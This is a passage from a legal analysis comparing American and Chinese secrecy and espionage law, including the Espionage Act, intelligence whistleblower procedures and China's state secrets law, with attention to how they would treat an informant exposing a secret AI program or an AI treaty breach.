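Section 793 protects information "relating to the national defense", a phrase the Act does not define. In Gorin v. United States (1941), the Supreme Court read it broadly, to include the armed forces and related preparations for war. The information need not be classified, but prosecutors must show that the government kept it closely held and that disclosure could damage the United States or help a foreign country. Courts tend to defer to the executive on this.

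A person can break section 793 by gathering information, even without telling anyone. The U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter lists protected places, including research laboratories under government control and sites where contractors develop "materials or instruments for use in time of war". A private AI laboratory with a military contract could be one of these places.

Prosecutors usually charge people who talk to the press under subsections (d) and (e). Subsection (d) applies to someone who had lawful access to the information, and (e) to someone who did not. Both also cover keeping documents without permission, so an employee who takes files home to prepare a complaint may already have committed a crime.

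The disclosure must be willful, which courts take to mean that the person knew it was unlawful, whether or not they wished the country harm. If the person passes on information by word of mouth, prosecutors must also prove that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Mulligan and Elsea cite a judge who held that this can largely be inferred when someone with a security clearance discloses classified information. Courts have not required this extra proof for documents and photographs. Photographs therefore make an informant slightly easier to convict than if she had only described what she saw, even though they make her report much more credible.

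Section 794 covers passing secrets to foreign governments, but its list of recipients also includes any "subject, or citizen" of a foreign country. German law leaves room to argue that an international inspector is not a foreign power's intermediary, but the American wording leaves much less, because most inspectors are citizens of some other country. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the informant intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would. In Gorin, the Supreme Court held that helping a foreign nation is enough even if the United States suffers no harm, and a report that the United States has broken a treaty arguably helps every other member of that treaty.

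Section 798 protects codes and communications intelligence, meaning information from intercepted messages and the methods of intercepting them. *Disclosure of classified information* (U.S. Code, 2011) requires the prosecutor to prove that the person acted knowingly and willfully, but not that the disclosure could cause harm. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law, the section allows people to answer a lawful request from a House or Senate committee.

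| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 793(a) and (b) | Gathering or copying defence information | Intent or reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| 793(d) and (e) | Giving defence information to anyone not entitled to it, or keeping it | Willful, with the additional requirement for information that is not in a document | 10 years |
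| 794(a) | Giving defence information to a foreign government, its agent or its citizen | Intent or reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
| 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | Knowing and willful | 10 years |

Courts can impose the death penalty only in limited circumstances, such as when the secrets directly concerned nuclear weapons or another major weapons system. Prosecutors charged Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency contractor who exposed mass surveillance, under sections 793 and 798.

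### Why good motives do not lead to an acquittal

Samuel Morison was the first person convicted under the Act for leaking to the press. He was a naval intelligence analyst who also worked part-time for the publisher of *Jane's Defence Weekly*. In 1984 he took three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier from a colleague's desk, cut off the markings and sent them to the magazine. He said the public should know about the Soviet naval build-up, though he also hoped for a full-time job at Jane's. In 1988 a federal appeals court rejected his lawyers' argument that Congress had written the Act for spies, because the wording covers anyone who willfully gives defence information to a person not entitled to it. Morison received a two-year prison sentence, and President Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

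Reality Winner had a stronger claim to have helped the public. In 2017, while working for a National Security Agency contractor, she mailed a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems to *The Intercept*, a news website. She pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison. Two former officials later told CBS that her leak had helped states protect the 2018 election.

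Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, disclosed something closer to government wrongdoing. He gave a reporter documents about American drone strikes, which *The Intercept* published in 2015. One showed that over five months of one operation in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten people killed in its airstrikes were not the intended targets. Before trial, prosecutors asked the judge to keep Hale's views on the drone program from the jury, arguing that they would distract from whether he had taken and passed on the documents. He pleaded guilty to one count under section 793(e), and in July 2021 the judge sentenced him to 45 months.

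Mulligan and Elsea found no case in which an American court had acquitted a leaker because the public interest justified the disclosure. Without that defence, a person facing several counts that each carry up to ten years in prison has a strong reason to plead guilty, as Winner and Hale did. Motive can affect the sentence, but the jury does not have to decide what it was, and judges can stop defendants from talking about it. At the 1973 trial of Daniel Ellsberg, who had copied a secret history of the Vietnam War, his lawyer asked him why he had done it, and the judge would not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

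Hale's judge told him he could have spoken out without taking any documents. That would have reduced the harm, but it probably would not have worked. Officials could easily have denied a figure for drone casualties that came from a former contractor with no evidence.

### When officials classify a crime

The presidential order's ban on classifying information to hide lawbreaking is much weaker in court than the Russian rule on environmental secrets that helped Nikitin, though an American informant might expect the two to work the same way.

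Section 793 applies whether or not the information is classified. If a secret training run relates to national defence and its disclosure could cause damage, the prosecutor can prove the offence even if the official who classified the file broke the classification order. Section 798 does require classified information, but a federal appeals court held in 1979, in a case about satellite secrets sold to the Soviet Union, that the defendant could not get an acquittal by showing that officials should never have classified the documents.

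The defendant would also have to prove why an official classified something, and the evidence is likely to be in other classified files. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge decides which secrets the defence may use at trial, and can replace them with summaries. The order itself gives private people no right they can enforce against the government.

Courts have not accepted that illegal conduct automatically loses its secrecy. In a freedom-of-information case in 2012, an appeals court let the CIA withhold records about waterboarding and rejected the argument that an unlawful practice cannot be a protected intelligence method. A defendant can still tell the jury that information classified only to avoid embarrassment could not damage national security. This argument might work for a file about fraud or wasted money, but it would be weak for one about a secret weapon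 or a powerful AI model, which can be both illegal and useful to an enemy.

### Restricted Data and AI research

Nuclear information can be secret without any official deciding to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data is Restricted Data from the moment it exists if it concerns the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, or the use of such material to produce energy. The data stays restricted unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government interprets the rule as covering even a private citizen who works out a bomb design alone from public sources.

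The claim that the government can classify a citizen's own ideas has had one serious test. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had used public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows such classification.

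Under the Atomic Energy Act, the maximum penalty for disclosing Restricted Data is life in prison if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and ten years if they only had reason to believe that the data would be used that way. A government employee or contractor who discloses it without that intent or reason to believe faces only a fine under the Act, though the Espionage Act may still apply.

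An AI model's answer about how to design a warhead could be Restricted Data, and so could the results of a test of what the model knows about warheads, although AI research as such is not. An employee who reported that a company had ignored a dangerous result from such a test would therefore have to leave out the details that made the result alarming.

No existing legal power makes private AI research secret from the moment it is created. The president's order on classified information covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Invention Secrecy Act lets officials impose secrecy on a private invention, and violating a secrecy order can bring up to two years in prison. But the Act works through patent applications, and a company can keep an AI training method to itself without filing one. Export controls can stop a company from sending technology abroad or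 sharing it with foreign employees, but they do not stop an American engineer from describing it to an American journalist.

Congress could write an equivalent of the Restricted Data rule for AI, and the courts would then face the question that *The Progressive* left open. But a government that ran its own AI program could put an informant inside it in nearly the same position without a new law. Officials could issue a classification guide listing the secret subjects, and staff would have to mark every new result on those subjects as they produced it.

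### How an intelligence employee can complain

In 1998, Congress created a separate complaint procedure for the intelligence agencies because the ordinary law protecting federal employees who report wrongdoing excludes those agencies. Employees and contractors of the 18 agencies and offices that make up the intelligence community can use it. According to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), the complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal against someone who reported such a matter. A disagreement about policy does not qualify.

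The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it, with comments, to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow the head's instructions on handling classified material.

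So the head of the accused agency is involved in either route. If the complaint creates a conflict of interest for an agency head, the inspector general can send it to the director of national intelligence, who coordinates all the agencies, or to the defence secretary. But the agency head decides whether there is a conflict. The arrangement also does little to help when the accused official is the director, or when the president ordered the program.

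Federal law forbids agencies from punishing someone for a complaint made through official channels, including by taking away their security clearance. *Making Lawful Disclosures*, a guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that employees and contractors who have exhausted their own agency's review can ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an external review. But an agency can defend a clearance decision by showing that it would probably have made the same decision without the complaint. Inspectors general cannot make an agency undo a reprisal, according to *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Courts cannot review how an agency handles a complaint, so an employee whose complaint stalls cannot ask a judge to intervene.

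DeVine notes that none of this protects someone who gives classified information to the media or a foreign government. The law also has no provision for reports to a treaty body.

Someone reporting on a secret AI program would also have to show that she had used the right procedure. If the defence or energy department ran the program outside the intelligence agencies, training the AI might not count as an "intelligence activity". Most civil servants outside the intelligence agencies can take classified evidence to their own inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates reprisals, and in limited cases to Congress. They can also appeal against a reprisal to an administrative board and then a court, which intelligence employees generally cannot do.

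### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

The procedure's best-known success began on 12 August 2019, when an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had asked Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days allowed. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, consulted the Justice Department instead of passing the complaint on. The department's lawyers advised that the call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, and that the deadline for passing on the complaint therefore did not apply.

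The intelligence committees received the complaint because Atkinson told them on 9 September that it existed, and two weeks of public pressure followed. The employee's account helped lead to Trump's impeachment that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

The employee had disclosed the call without giving secrets to a newspaper and was not prosecuted. This worked partly because the inspector general was willing to challenge his superiors. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020, and supporters of the president circulated a name that they said was the employee's. DeVine points out that the duty to protect an informant's identity applies to the inspector general but not to a politician or journalist who learns the name.

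Congress later closed the two gaps that the Justice Department had used. Inspectors general now have sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, and a complaint to the intelligence community's inspector general no longer has to involve a matter under the authority of the director of national intelligence.

### The Gabbard complaint of 2025

These changes did not prevent a longer delay. On 21 May 2025 another intelligence employee complained about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The employee alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. In June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The employee chose to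 go directly to Congress, as the law allowed.

This step required security instructions from Gabbard's office, and the deadlines of 14 and seven days did not cover it. Bertrand reported in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (2026) that the inspector general's office asked for the instructions at least monthly. A new inspector general, Christopher Fox, attributed the delay to the complexity of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown and staff changes. CBS News reported in *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* that the top lawyer in Gabbard's office could not view the complaint until December. White House lawyers then considered whether to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications from Congress.

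Fox took the complaint to congressional leaders on 2 February 2026, more than eight months after the employee filed it and on the same day the *Wall Street Journal* revealed its existence. The leaders could read it but had to give it back. When the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, offered to brief lawmakers himself, Gabbard's general counsel warned that Bakaj or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material, according to AP's *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026).

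The complaint may have had little substance. Johnson, a career official, had doubted the first allegation, and Fox wrote that he would probably not have treated the matter as urgent. Republican committee leaders called the complaint an attempt to smear Gabbard or undermine the president. But Fox had worked as an aide to Gabbard, and nobody has publicly resolved the second allegation. Gabbard said she had not known until December that the complaint was waiting for her approval. Even if that is true, her office was able to keep a complaint about her from Congress for months.

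Salon's *Tulsi Gabbard's conflict of interest — and hypocrisy* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer who has represented Snowden, calls the system an abject failure. The Ukraine complaint shows that this is an overstatement, but the writer has reason to be sceptical. Another of her clients, the NSA official Thomas Drake, was among the first to use the procedure. He later talked to a reporter, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act with keeping documents. In 2011 they dropped those charges and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

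The channel also depends on who the inspector general is. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that Trump has dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general. An employee deciding whether to report a program the president cares about has to consider that the inspector general who receives the complaint may be dismissed too.

### Whether AI laws reach classified work

There is no public sign that the United States had classified frontier AI research as a whole by late 2026, and the leading companies still sold their models to the public. Some of their government work is secret, however. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic announced models for agencies that handle classified information. An AI company's employee may therefore work with trade secrets on one project and state secrets on another.

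For people who reveal trade secrets, the main risks are losing their jobs and losing money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former AI employees then complained in an open letter that whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws cover illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

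The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of that gap. It would forbid AI companies to retaliate against employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a serious danger, even if the danger broke no law. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill was still pending in early November. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

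The bill would protect an informant's job but would not change the Espionage Act. A company engineer on a classified contract might win her job back under the bill and still go to prison for what she disclosed. The bill covers people who work for AI companies, so a federal employee in a government laboratory would have to rely on the older procedures. Another law already gives employees of most Defense Department contractors comparable protection if they report a violation of law related to the contract to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and they can eventually sue. That law excludes work for the intelligence agencies.

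California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that develop the most powerful AI models when they report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The final text mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who learns of a danger by chance might not be protected.

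SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An informant could argue that a program in breach of a treaty is not lawful, but California cannot permit anyone to reveal federal secrets. Showing classified files to a state official who had no right to see them would be the same federal offence as showing them to a reporter. SB 53 may also not last in its present form. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft House bill that has its own protections for informants but would override state laws on model development for three years.

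### The case for a public-interest defence

In 2022 Representative Rashida Tlaib proposed adding a public-interest defence to the Espionage Act. Congress did not adopt the idea.

One objection to a public-interest defence is that the government might have to reveal more secrets at trial so that jurors could weigh the disclosure's harm against its benefit. Prosecutors might drop strong cases to avoid this. The defence could also weaken the official channel, because an employee who expected a sympathetic jury would have less reason to spend months waiting for an inspector general. Millions of Americans hold security clearances, and poor judgment by even a small share of them could do a great deal of damage.

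Secret evidence is a real but manageable problem, since judges already decide in closed hearings which classified facts a jury may see and in what form. The effect on the official channel would depend on the law's wording. Canada's law generally requires a defendant to have reported the matter to their own department and then to an independent review body before going public, unless disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury. A similar American rule would encourage people to use the official channel and give officials a reason not to let complaints sit for eight months.

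Fairness is another argument for a defence. David Petraeus, a former general and director of the CIA, gave his biographer notebooks containing highly classified information, including the names of covert officers. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2015 and received probation and a $100,000 fine. His biographer had a clearance and did not publish the secrets, so the harm was smaller than it could have been. But Petraeus had no wrongdoing to expose, while Hale got almost four years even though he at least believed he was exposing some. Prosecutors already decide which leakers deserve leniency, and a defence would give juries some say.

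A narrow defence would acquit fewer people than either side tends to assume. Suppose it required a genuine violation by the government, an attempt to use the official channel, and disclosure of no more than was necessary. Morison would fail because his photographs showed a Soviet shipyard. Winner would fail because she exposed Russian misconduct and had not complained internally first. Hale had the best case of the three, but he took many documents and would have had to persuade the court that the drone strikes were unlawful.

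An engineer who could prove that her government had exceeded a treaty limit on AI training would fit such a defence better than any of them. Congress would need to name treaty violations explicitly, though. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but the Supreme Court held in Medellín v. Texas (2008) that American courts cannot enforce some of them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Otherwise, a prosecutor could agree that the United States had violated the treaty and still argue that nobody had broken American law.

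## China's state secrets law

China's secrecy law, unlike the American classification order, contains no rule against classifying information to hide a crime. After someone discloses information, officials can certify that it was a state secret. Courts can impose the death penalty in the gravest cases of supplying secrets to anyone abroad. Chinese courts have applied these laws to a researcher who sold military codes to a foreign spy agency and to a 71-year-old journalist whom prosecutors accused of sending a Communist Party document to a magazine.

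### What officials may classify

The legislature revised the 1988 Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, and the new version took effect that May. The official Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that officials have designated by the legal procedure, and that only certain people may know for a certain time. The permitted subjects include defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, and any other matter that the national secrecy administration chooses. Possible harm to the country's political or economic interests is enough for a matter to qualify. A report that merely embarrassed the government abroad could therefore reveal a state secret in China, though not in Germany.

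The law also covers political parties' secrets that meet the same test, and it puts the Communist Party in charge of all secrecy work.

The head of each agency or work unit, or someone the head appoints, approves its classifications. If an employee learns that her director has broken a treaty, the same director may therefore decide whether the violation is secret. Central and provincial agencies can use all three levels (top secret, highly secret and secret), which normally last up to 30, 20 and 10 years. City agencies can use only the lower two.

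A Chinese defendant could not easily use Alexander Nikitin's argument that the state had no valid published list of secrets. The secrecy administration and the central ministries write detailed lists of secret subjects, but Article 15 requires them to publish the lists only within the "relevant scope", which need not include the public.

The State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), the regulations that implement the law, let an agency that disagrees with a classification raise an objection with the body that made it and then go to the secrecy administration. Meanwhile, everyone must apply the highest level that either side proposes. The regulations give individual employees no such procedure, while an American employee can at least challenge a marking internally. Under the law, officials who classify too much can be disciplined, but only if this has serious consequences.

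The 2024 revision added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if disclosed. Civil servants already had a duty to protect them, and the revision required agencies to do so systematically. Each central agency now defines its own list. A serious leak can lead to discipline, but the ordinary crime of leaking state secrets does not apply. An employee who sends a work secret abroad faces more legal risk, because the crime of supplying information to foreigners is broader.

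### Leaving the job or the country

An employee who leaves a secret post must still protect the secrets she knows, and the law sets no date when this duty ends. She must also return all secret materials, sign a new pledge and go through a cooling-off period, whose length the employer sets. During this period she may not take certain jobs or go abroad except as the rules allow.

People in secret posts also need approval for every trip abroad, and officials must refuse it if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to the national interest. If Mordechai Vanunu had worked in China, these ordinary employment rules could have kept him from leaving the country before he disclosed anything. In 2026 the authorities introduced similar controls for leading AI staff at private companies and then for some of their families, according to The Business Times' *China broadens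 travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

### The crimes and their penalties

The secrecy law mostly provides for disciplinary action and refers serious cases to the Criminal Law. The table leaves out the separate, often harsher articles for soldiers.

| Article of the Criminal Law | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 109 | Defection by an official who leaves their post while on duty, or by any state employee who holds state secrets | Up to 5 years, or 5 to 10 if serious. Holding secrets counts against the defendant |
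| 110 | Joining a spy organization or accepting its tasks | 10 years to life, or 3 to 10 years if minor |
| 111 | Stealing, buying or unlawfully supplying state secrets or intelligence for an institution, organization or person outside the border | 5 to 10 years, up to 5 if minor, 10 years to life if especially serious |
| 282 | Obtaining state secrets by theft, spying or purchase | Up to 3 years, or 3 to 7 if serious |
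| 398 | Leaking state secrets, deliberately or by negligence | Up to 3 years if serious, 3 to 7 if especially serious |

Article 113 allows the death penalty for the crimes in articles 110 and 111 if they cause especially grave harm and the circumstances are especially vile. Defection under article 109 does not carry the death penalty, but a defector who also hands over secrets can face a charge under article 111.

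Under the Supreme People's Court's 2001 interpretation of article 111, supplying one top secret item or three highly secret ones counts as especially serious, so the sentence starts at ten years. The court also defined "intelligence" as information that concerns national security and interests and either is not yet public or should not be. Courts can therefore convict someone of supplying intelligence that was never classified.

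The same interpretation treats publication more leniently than a private report, much as German law does. Posting a state secret on the internet is a crime under article 398, which carries a maximum of seven years in prison, while emailing it to a foreign recipient is a crime under article 111. The difference helps an informant less than it would in Germany, because Chinese newspapers and websites are subject to party censorship and most outlets willing to publish a report of official wrongdoing are abroad.

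The 2023 counter-espionage law further widened the definition of espionage. Zhuang explains in *China sentences official to death for passing state secrets to foreign spy* that the definition used to cover state secrets and intelligence and now extends to any documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests. The foreign party does not have to be a spy agency. The law does not replace the Criminal Law's definitions, but it lets state security officers investigate people, detain them for up to 15 days for espionage too minor to be a crime, and stop them from leaving the country.

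### Certifying a secret after the event

When investigators in a leak case are unsure whether something was a state secret, they ask the national secrecy administration or its provincial branch. The regulations give officials 30 days to answer and allow a 30-day extension, not counting time spent consulting experts. The administration that certifies the secret also helps write the lists of secret subjects. Courts generally accept its answer, and they hear such cases behind closed doors. In national security cases, a lawyer needs the investigators' permission to visit a client during the investigation.

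Under the 2001 interpretation, a defendant cannot rely on the absence of a secrecy marking if he knew or should have known that the matter concerned national security and interests.

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a newspaper editor in Changsha, sent a New York website his notes on a Communist Party instruction about how the press should handle the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Secrecy officials certified the contents as top secret, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, the minimum for especially serious cases. Xue Feng, an American geologist, was sentenced to eight years in 2010 for arranging the sale of a database on Chinese oil wells to his employer, an American consulting firm. His supporters said that officials had classified the database only after the sale.

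Certification has a legitimate purpose. If a spy photographs an unmarked weapon or takes notes at a secret meeting, a court needs someone to explain how sensitive the information was. But an expert who works for the accuser should not make the final decision, particularly when the information exposes the accuser's own misconduct.

### Gao Yu and Document No. 9

Police detained Gao Yu in April 2014. She had already served about five years in the 1990s for leaking state secrets. Prosecutors accused her of sending the text of Document No. 9 to Mirror Media, a Chinese-language publisher in the United States. The document, which the party's central office had circulated a year earlier, told officials to resist seven ideas the party considered dangerous, including constitutional democracy, civil society and an independent press.

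Gao confessed on state television, then retracted the confession, saying she had made it to protect her son, whom the police had also detained. Ho Pin, who ran Mirror Media, denied that she was his source. Official websites had carried summaries of the document before Mirror published it. The court still convicted her under article 111 in April 2015 and sentenced her to seven years. In November a higher court cut this to five, and the authorities let her serve the rest outside prison because she was seriously ill.

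The document contained no weapon designs and named no agents. Gao's disclosure, if she made it, let Chinese citizens read their rulers' instructions on freedoms the constitution promises them. No evidence emerged of payment by a foreign government, and article 111 did not require such payment.

### The papers from Xinjiang

Between 2019 and 2022, foreign journalists and researchers published several collections of official documents about the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the Xinjiang region. In November 2019, *The New York Times* described 403 pages leaked by a member of the Chinese political establishment who hoped disclosure would prevent Xi Jinping and other leaders from escaping blame. Eight days later, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, which included a 2017 manual for running the camps, with orders to prevent escapes,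 double-lock doors and keep detainees under constant video surveillance. A hacker supplied the Xinjiang Police Files, published in 2022, which included photographs of more than 2,800 detainees.

Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur woman living in the Netherlands, said in December 2019 that she had helped leak the China Cables. She told reporters that Chinese security officers had met her former husband in Dubai and tried to recruit him to spy on her. She hoped speaking publicly would make her safer.

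China's embassy in London called the China Cables fabricated, which would mean that nobody had leaked a secret. Yet people in Xinjiang told the Associated Press that officials responded by tightening control of information and destroying records. There is no public record of a trial of the person who gave the documents to *The New York Times*. That person may have escaped detection, or a court may have tried them in secret.

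These informants most resemble the engineer who reports a banned weapon. The documents concerned conduct that the UN human rights office said in 2022 might amount to crimes against humanity, and China has joined the treaties against torture and racial discrimination. The documents also show the value of written evidence. Former detainees and Sayragul Sauytbay, who had worked in a camp, had already described the abuses, but the government could dismiss a witness as a liar more easily than its own manual.

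### People who sold secrets

The known death sentences were given to people who, according to officials, dealt with foreign intelligence services for money. Huang Yu, who worked on secret communications systems, sent military codes to a foreign spy agency after losing his place in his unit, and later tricked his wife into copying more material. China executed him in May 2016, and a state security documentary gave the details in 2024, according to the Bangkok Post's *China reveals it executed scientist for spying in 2016*.

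In November 2024 the Ministry of State Security announced a death sentence for a former government employee called Zhang, who had sold top secret material after leaving his job. A colleague who helped him was sentenced to six years, according to AFP's *China Says Ex-government Worker To Be Executed For Spying* (2024). In March 2025 the ministry announced a death sentence for Liu, an assistant engineer at a research institute. On 23 November 2026 a publisher linked to the secrecy administration reported the case of an official called Ma, whom a foreign service had recruited during a posting abroad. The service gave him a laptop for sending reports and paid him monthly, for a total of over a million yuan (about $150,000).

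Outsiders can check very little of this. The Associated Press' *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026) notes that Chinese courts do not usually publish state security cases. The announcement about Ma omitted the foreign country, the date of his sentence, and whether he was still alive. News reports agree that he passed on 35 classified items but differ on how secret they were. China also treats the number of executions it carries out as a state secret.

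According to the ministry, as reported in Shine's *China sentences ex-engineer to death for spying*, Liu believed his institute had treated him unfairly and copied secret papers to use for revenge or blackmail against his superiors. He later fell into debt and sold them. The ministry's account may well be true, but an informant might also copy papers to use against his superiors, and nobody outside the case knows what the papers contained or what Liu would have told the public about them.

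The Australian writer Yang Hengjun doesn't fit neatly into either group. A Beijing court heard his case in secret and gave him a suspended death sentence for espionage in February 2024. Such sentences normally become life imprisonment after two years. Yang denied spying.

### What a citizen may lawfully report

Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to criticize any state body or official, and to report violations of the law to the state bodies responsible. Nobody may suppress such complaints or retaliate against the people who make them. Under the Criminal Law, an official who abuses his power to retaliate can go to prison for up to seven years. But article 53 of the constitution also obliges citizens to keep state secrets, and article 41 does not protect complaints to foreign recipients.

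The main official channel is the system of supervisory commissions, which investigate corruption and abuse of office. The national commission shares its offices and staff with the party's discipline inspectors. It has punished very senior people, so a factory manager who hid a weapons violation from Beijing would have reason to fear it. But if the party leadership ordered the violation, the commission would be investigating the people it answers to.

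Delivering the evidence is also risky. The secrecy law forbids copying secrets without authority, sending them by ordinary post or courier, or transmitting them over an unprotected network. Anyone not already approved to see a secret needs permission from the head of a unit. An engineer who mails a file to the supervisory commission could break these rules. She would do better to tell the commission in person where the file is and let its investigators fetch it.

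The implementing regulations require the secrecy administration to safeguard the rights of citizens who report breaches of secrecy, and people who promptly report a leak can receive a reward. A colleague who turned in the engineer would therefore have a clearer promise of protection than she would.

Two cases suggest that the outcome depends heavily on what the leadership wants. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told the press that one Beijing hospital had 60 patients with SARS, a new and deadly lung disease. The health minister had admitted to 12 cases in the whole city. Information about epidemics could then be a state secret. Within two weeks the party removed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and state media praised Jiang's honesty, but the authorities detained him the next year for a letter about the Tiananmen killings. According to the papers that *The New York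 Times* obtained, Wang Yongzhi, a county official in Xinjiang, quietly released more than 7,000 detainees but never went public, and the party had him prosecuted.

### Does any rule excuse the disclosure of an unlawful secret?

The secrecy law and its regulations contain no public-interest defence. They also do not exclude violations of law from the definition of a state secret, whereas German law excludes breaches of arms limits. The closest protection is article 5 of the regulations, which forbids agencies to classify anything that the law requires them to make public. This could help someone who revealed pollution figures that an agency had a duty to publish. It would help someone who revealed a secret weapons plant much less, because no Chinese law requires the army to publish a list of its laboratories.

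A defence lawyer could also plead necessity, which excuses harm a person had to cause to avert an immediate danger to the public. This might cover a warning about a gas leak at the plant. A court would probably not accept a hidden treaty breach as an immediate danger.

### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials defend these laws as protection against foreign spies. A legislative official quoted in Xinhua's *China adopts revised Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) said the revision would help safeguard national sovereignty and security. In the Mengcheng government's *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024), another official said the risks were unprecedented and the party therefore had to keep firm control of secrecy work. He also presented the new yearly review of classified material as a way to make more information available.

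The threat is real. The five most-watched videos on the CIA's YouTube channel are recruiting advertisements in Mandarin, according to the Associated Press. Any government would prosecute Huang for selling its military codes. But this argument does not justify imprisoning Shi for describing an instruction to journalists, or letting officials keep their own crimes secret.

### How much AI research is secret

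Much Chinese AI work is not secret, since companies publish research papers and let anyone download their models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October 2026 DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration that allows them to release models openly and license them abroad.

Work for the army or another state body can be a state secret under the ordinary rules, because science and technology are on the law's list of subjects that can be secret. A private company that does secret work must follow the secrecy rules, and the staff who do that work must normally be Chinese citizens. The law also covers data that becomes secret only when combined, which could include a training set assembled from harmless records.

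The government has been adding other controls that affect commercial AI. Trade secret rules that took effect in June 2026 cover data and algorithms, according to The Straits Times' *China adds data and AI to trade secret rules to block leaks*. Since 2021 the Criminal Law has made it a separate crime to supply trade secrets to foreign bodies, punishable in serious cases by more than five years in prison.

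In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. It would restrict exports of the core technology of some other powerful models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a threshold of 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for models trained on data that the state considers important. A model could also qualify by ranking among the world's top ten. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

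Export controls can apply to technology that is not classified. A company may need a licence to send its model abroad even though thousands of employees and customers know how it works. Officials also seem to think that current law leaves a gap. At meetings with AI companies in the summer of 2026, they discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law, according to one person quoted in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. They would have had less reason to discuss this if every such leak already counted as disclosing a state secret. But the gap is smaller than it looks, because prosecutors could call a private company's unpublished result "intelligence" even if it has not been classified.

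### If the recipient is a treaty body

Suppose China joined a treaty limiting AI training and secretly exceeded the limit, and an engineer at a state laboratory sent the treaty's inspectors a record of how much computing power the laboratory used. She could not argue, as she might in Germany, that inspectors fall outside the offence, because article 111 covers any institution, organization or person outside the border. The prosecutor would not have to prove that she took money or wanted to harm China.

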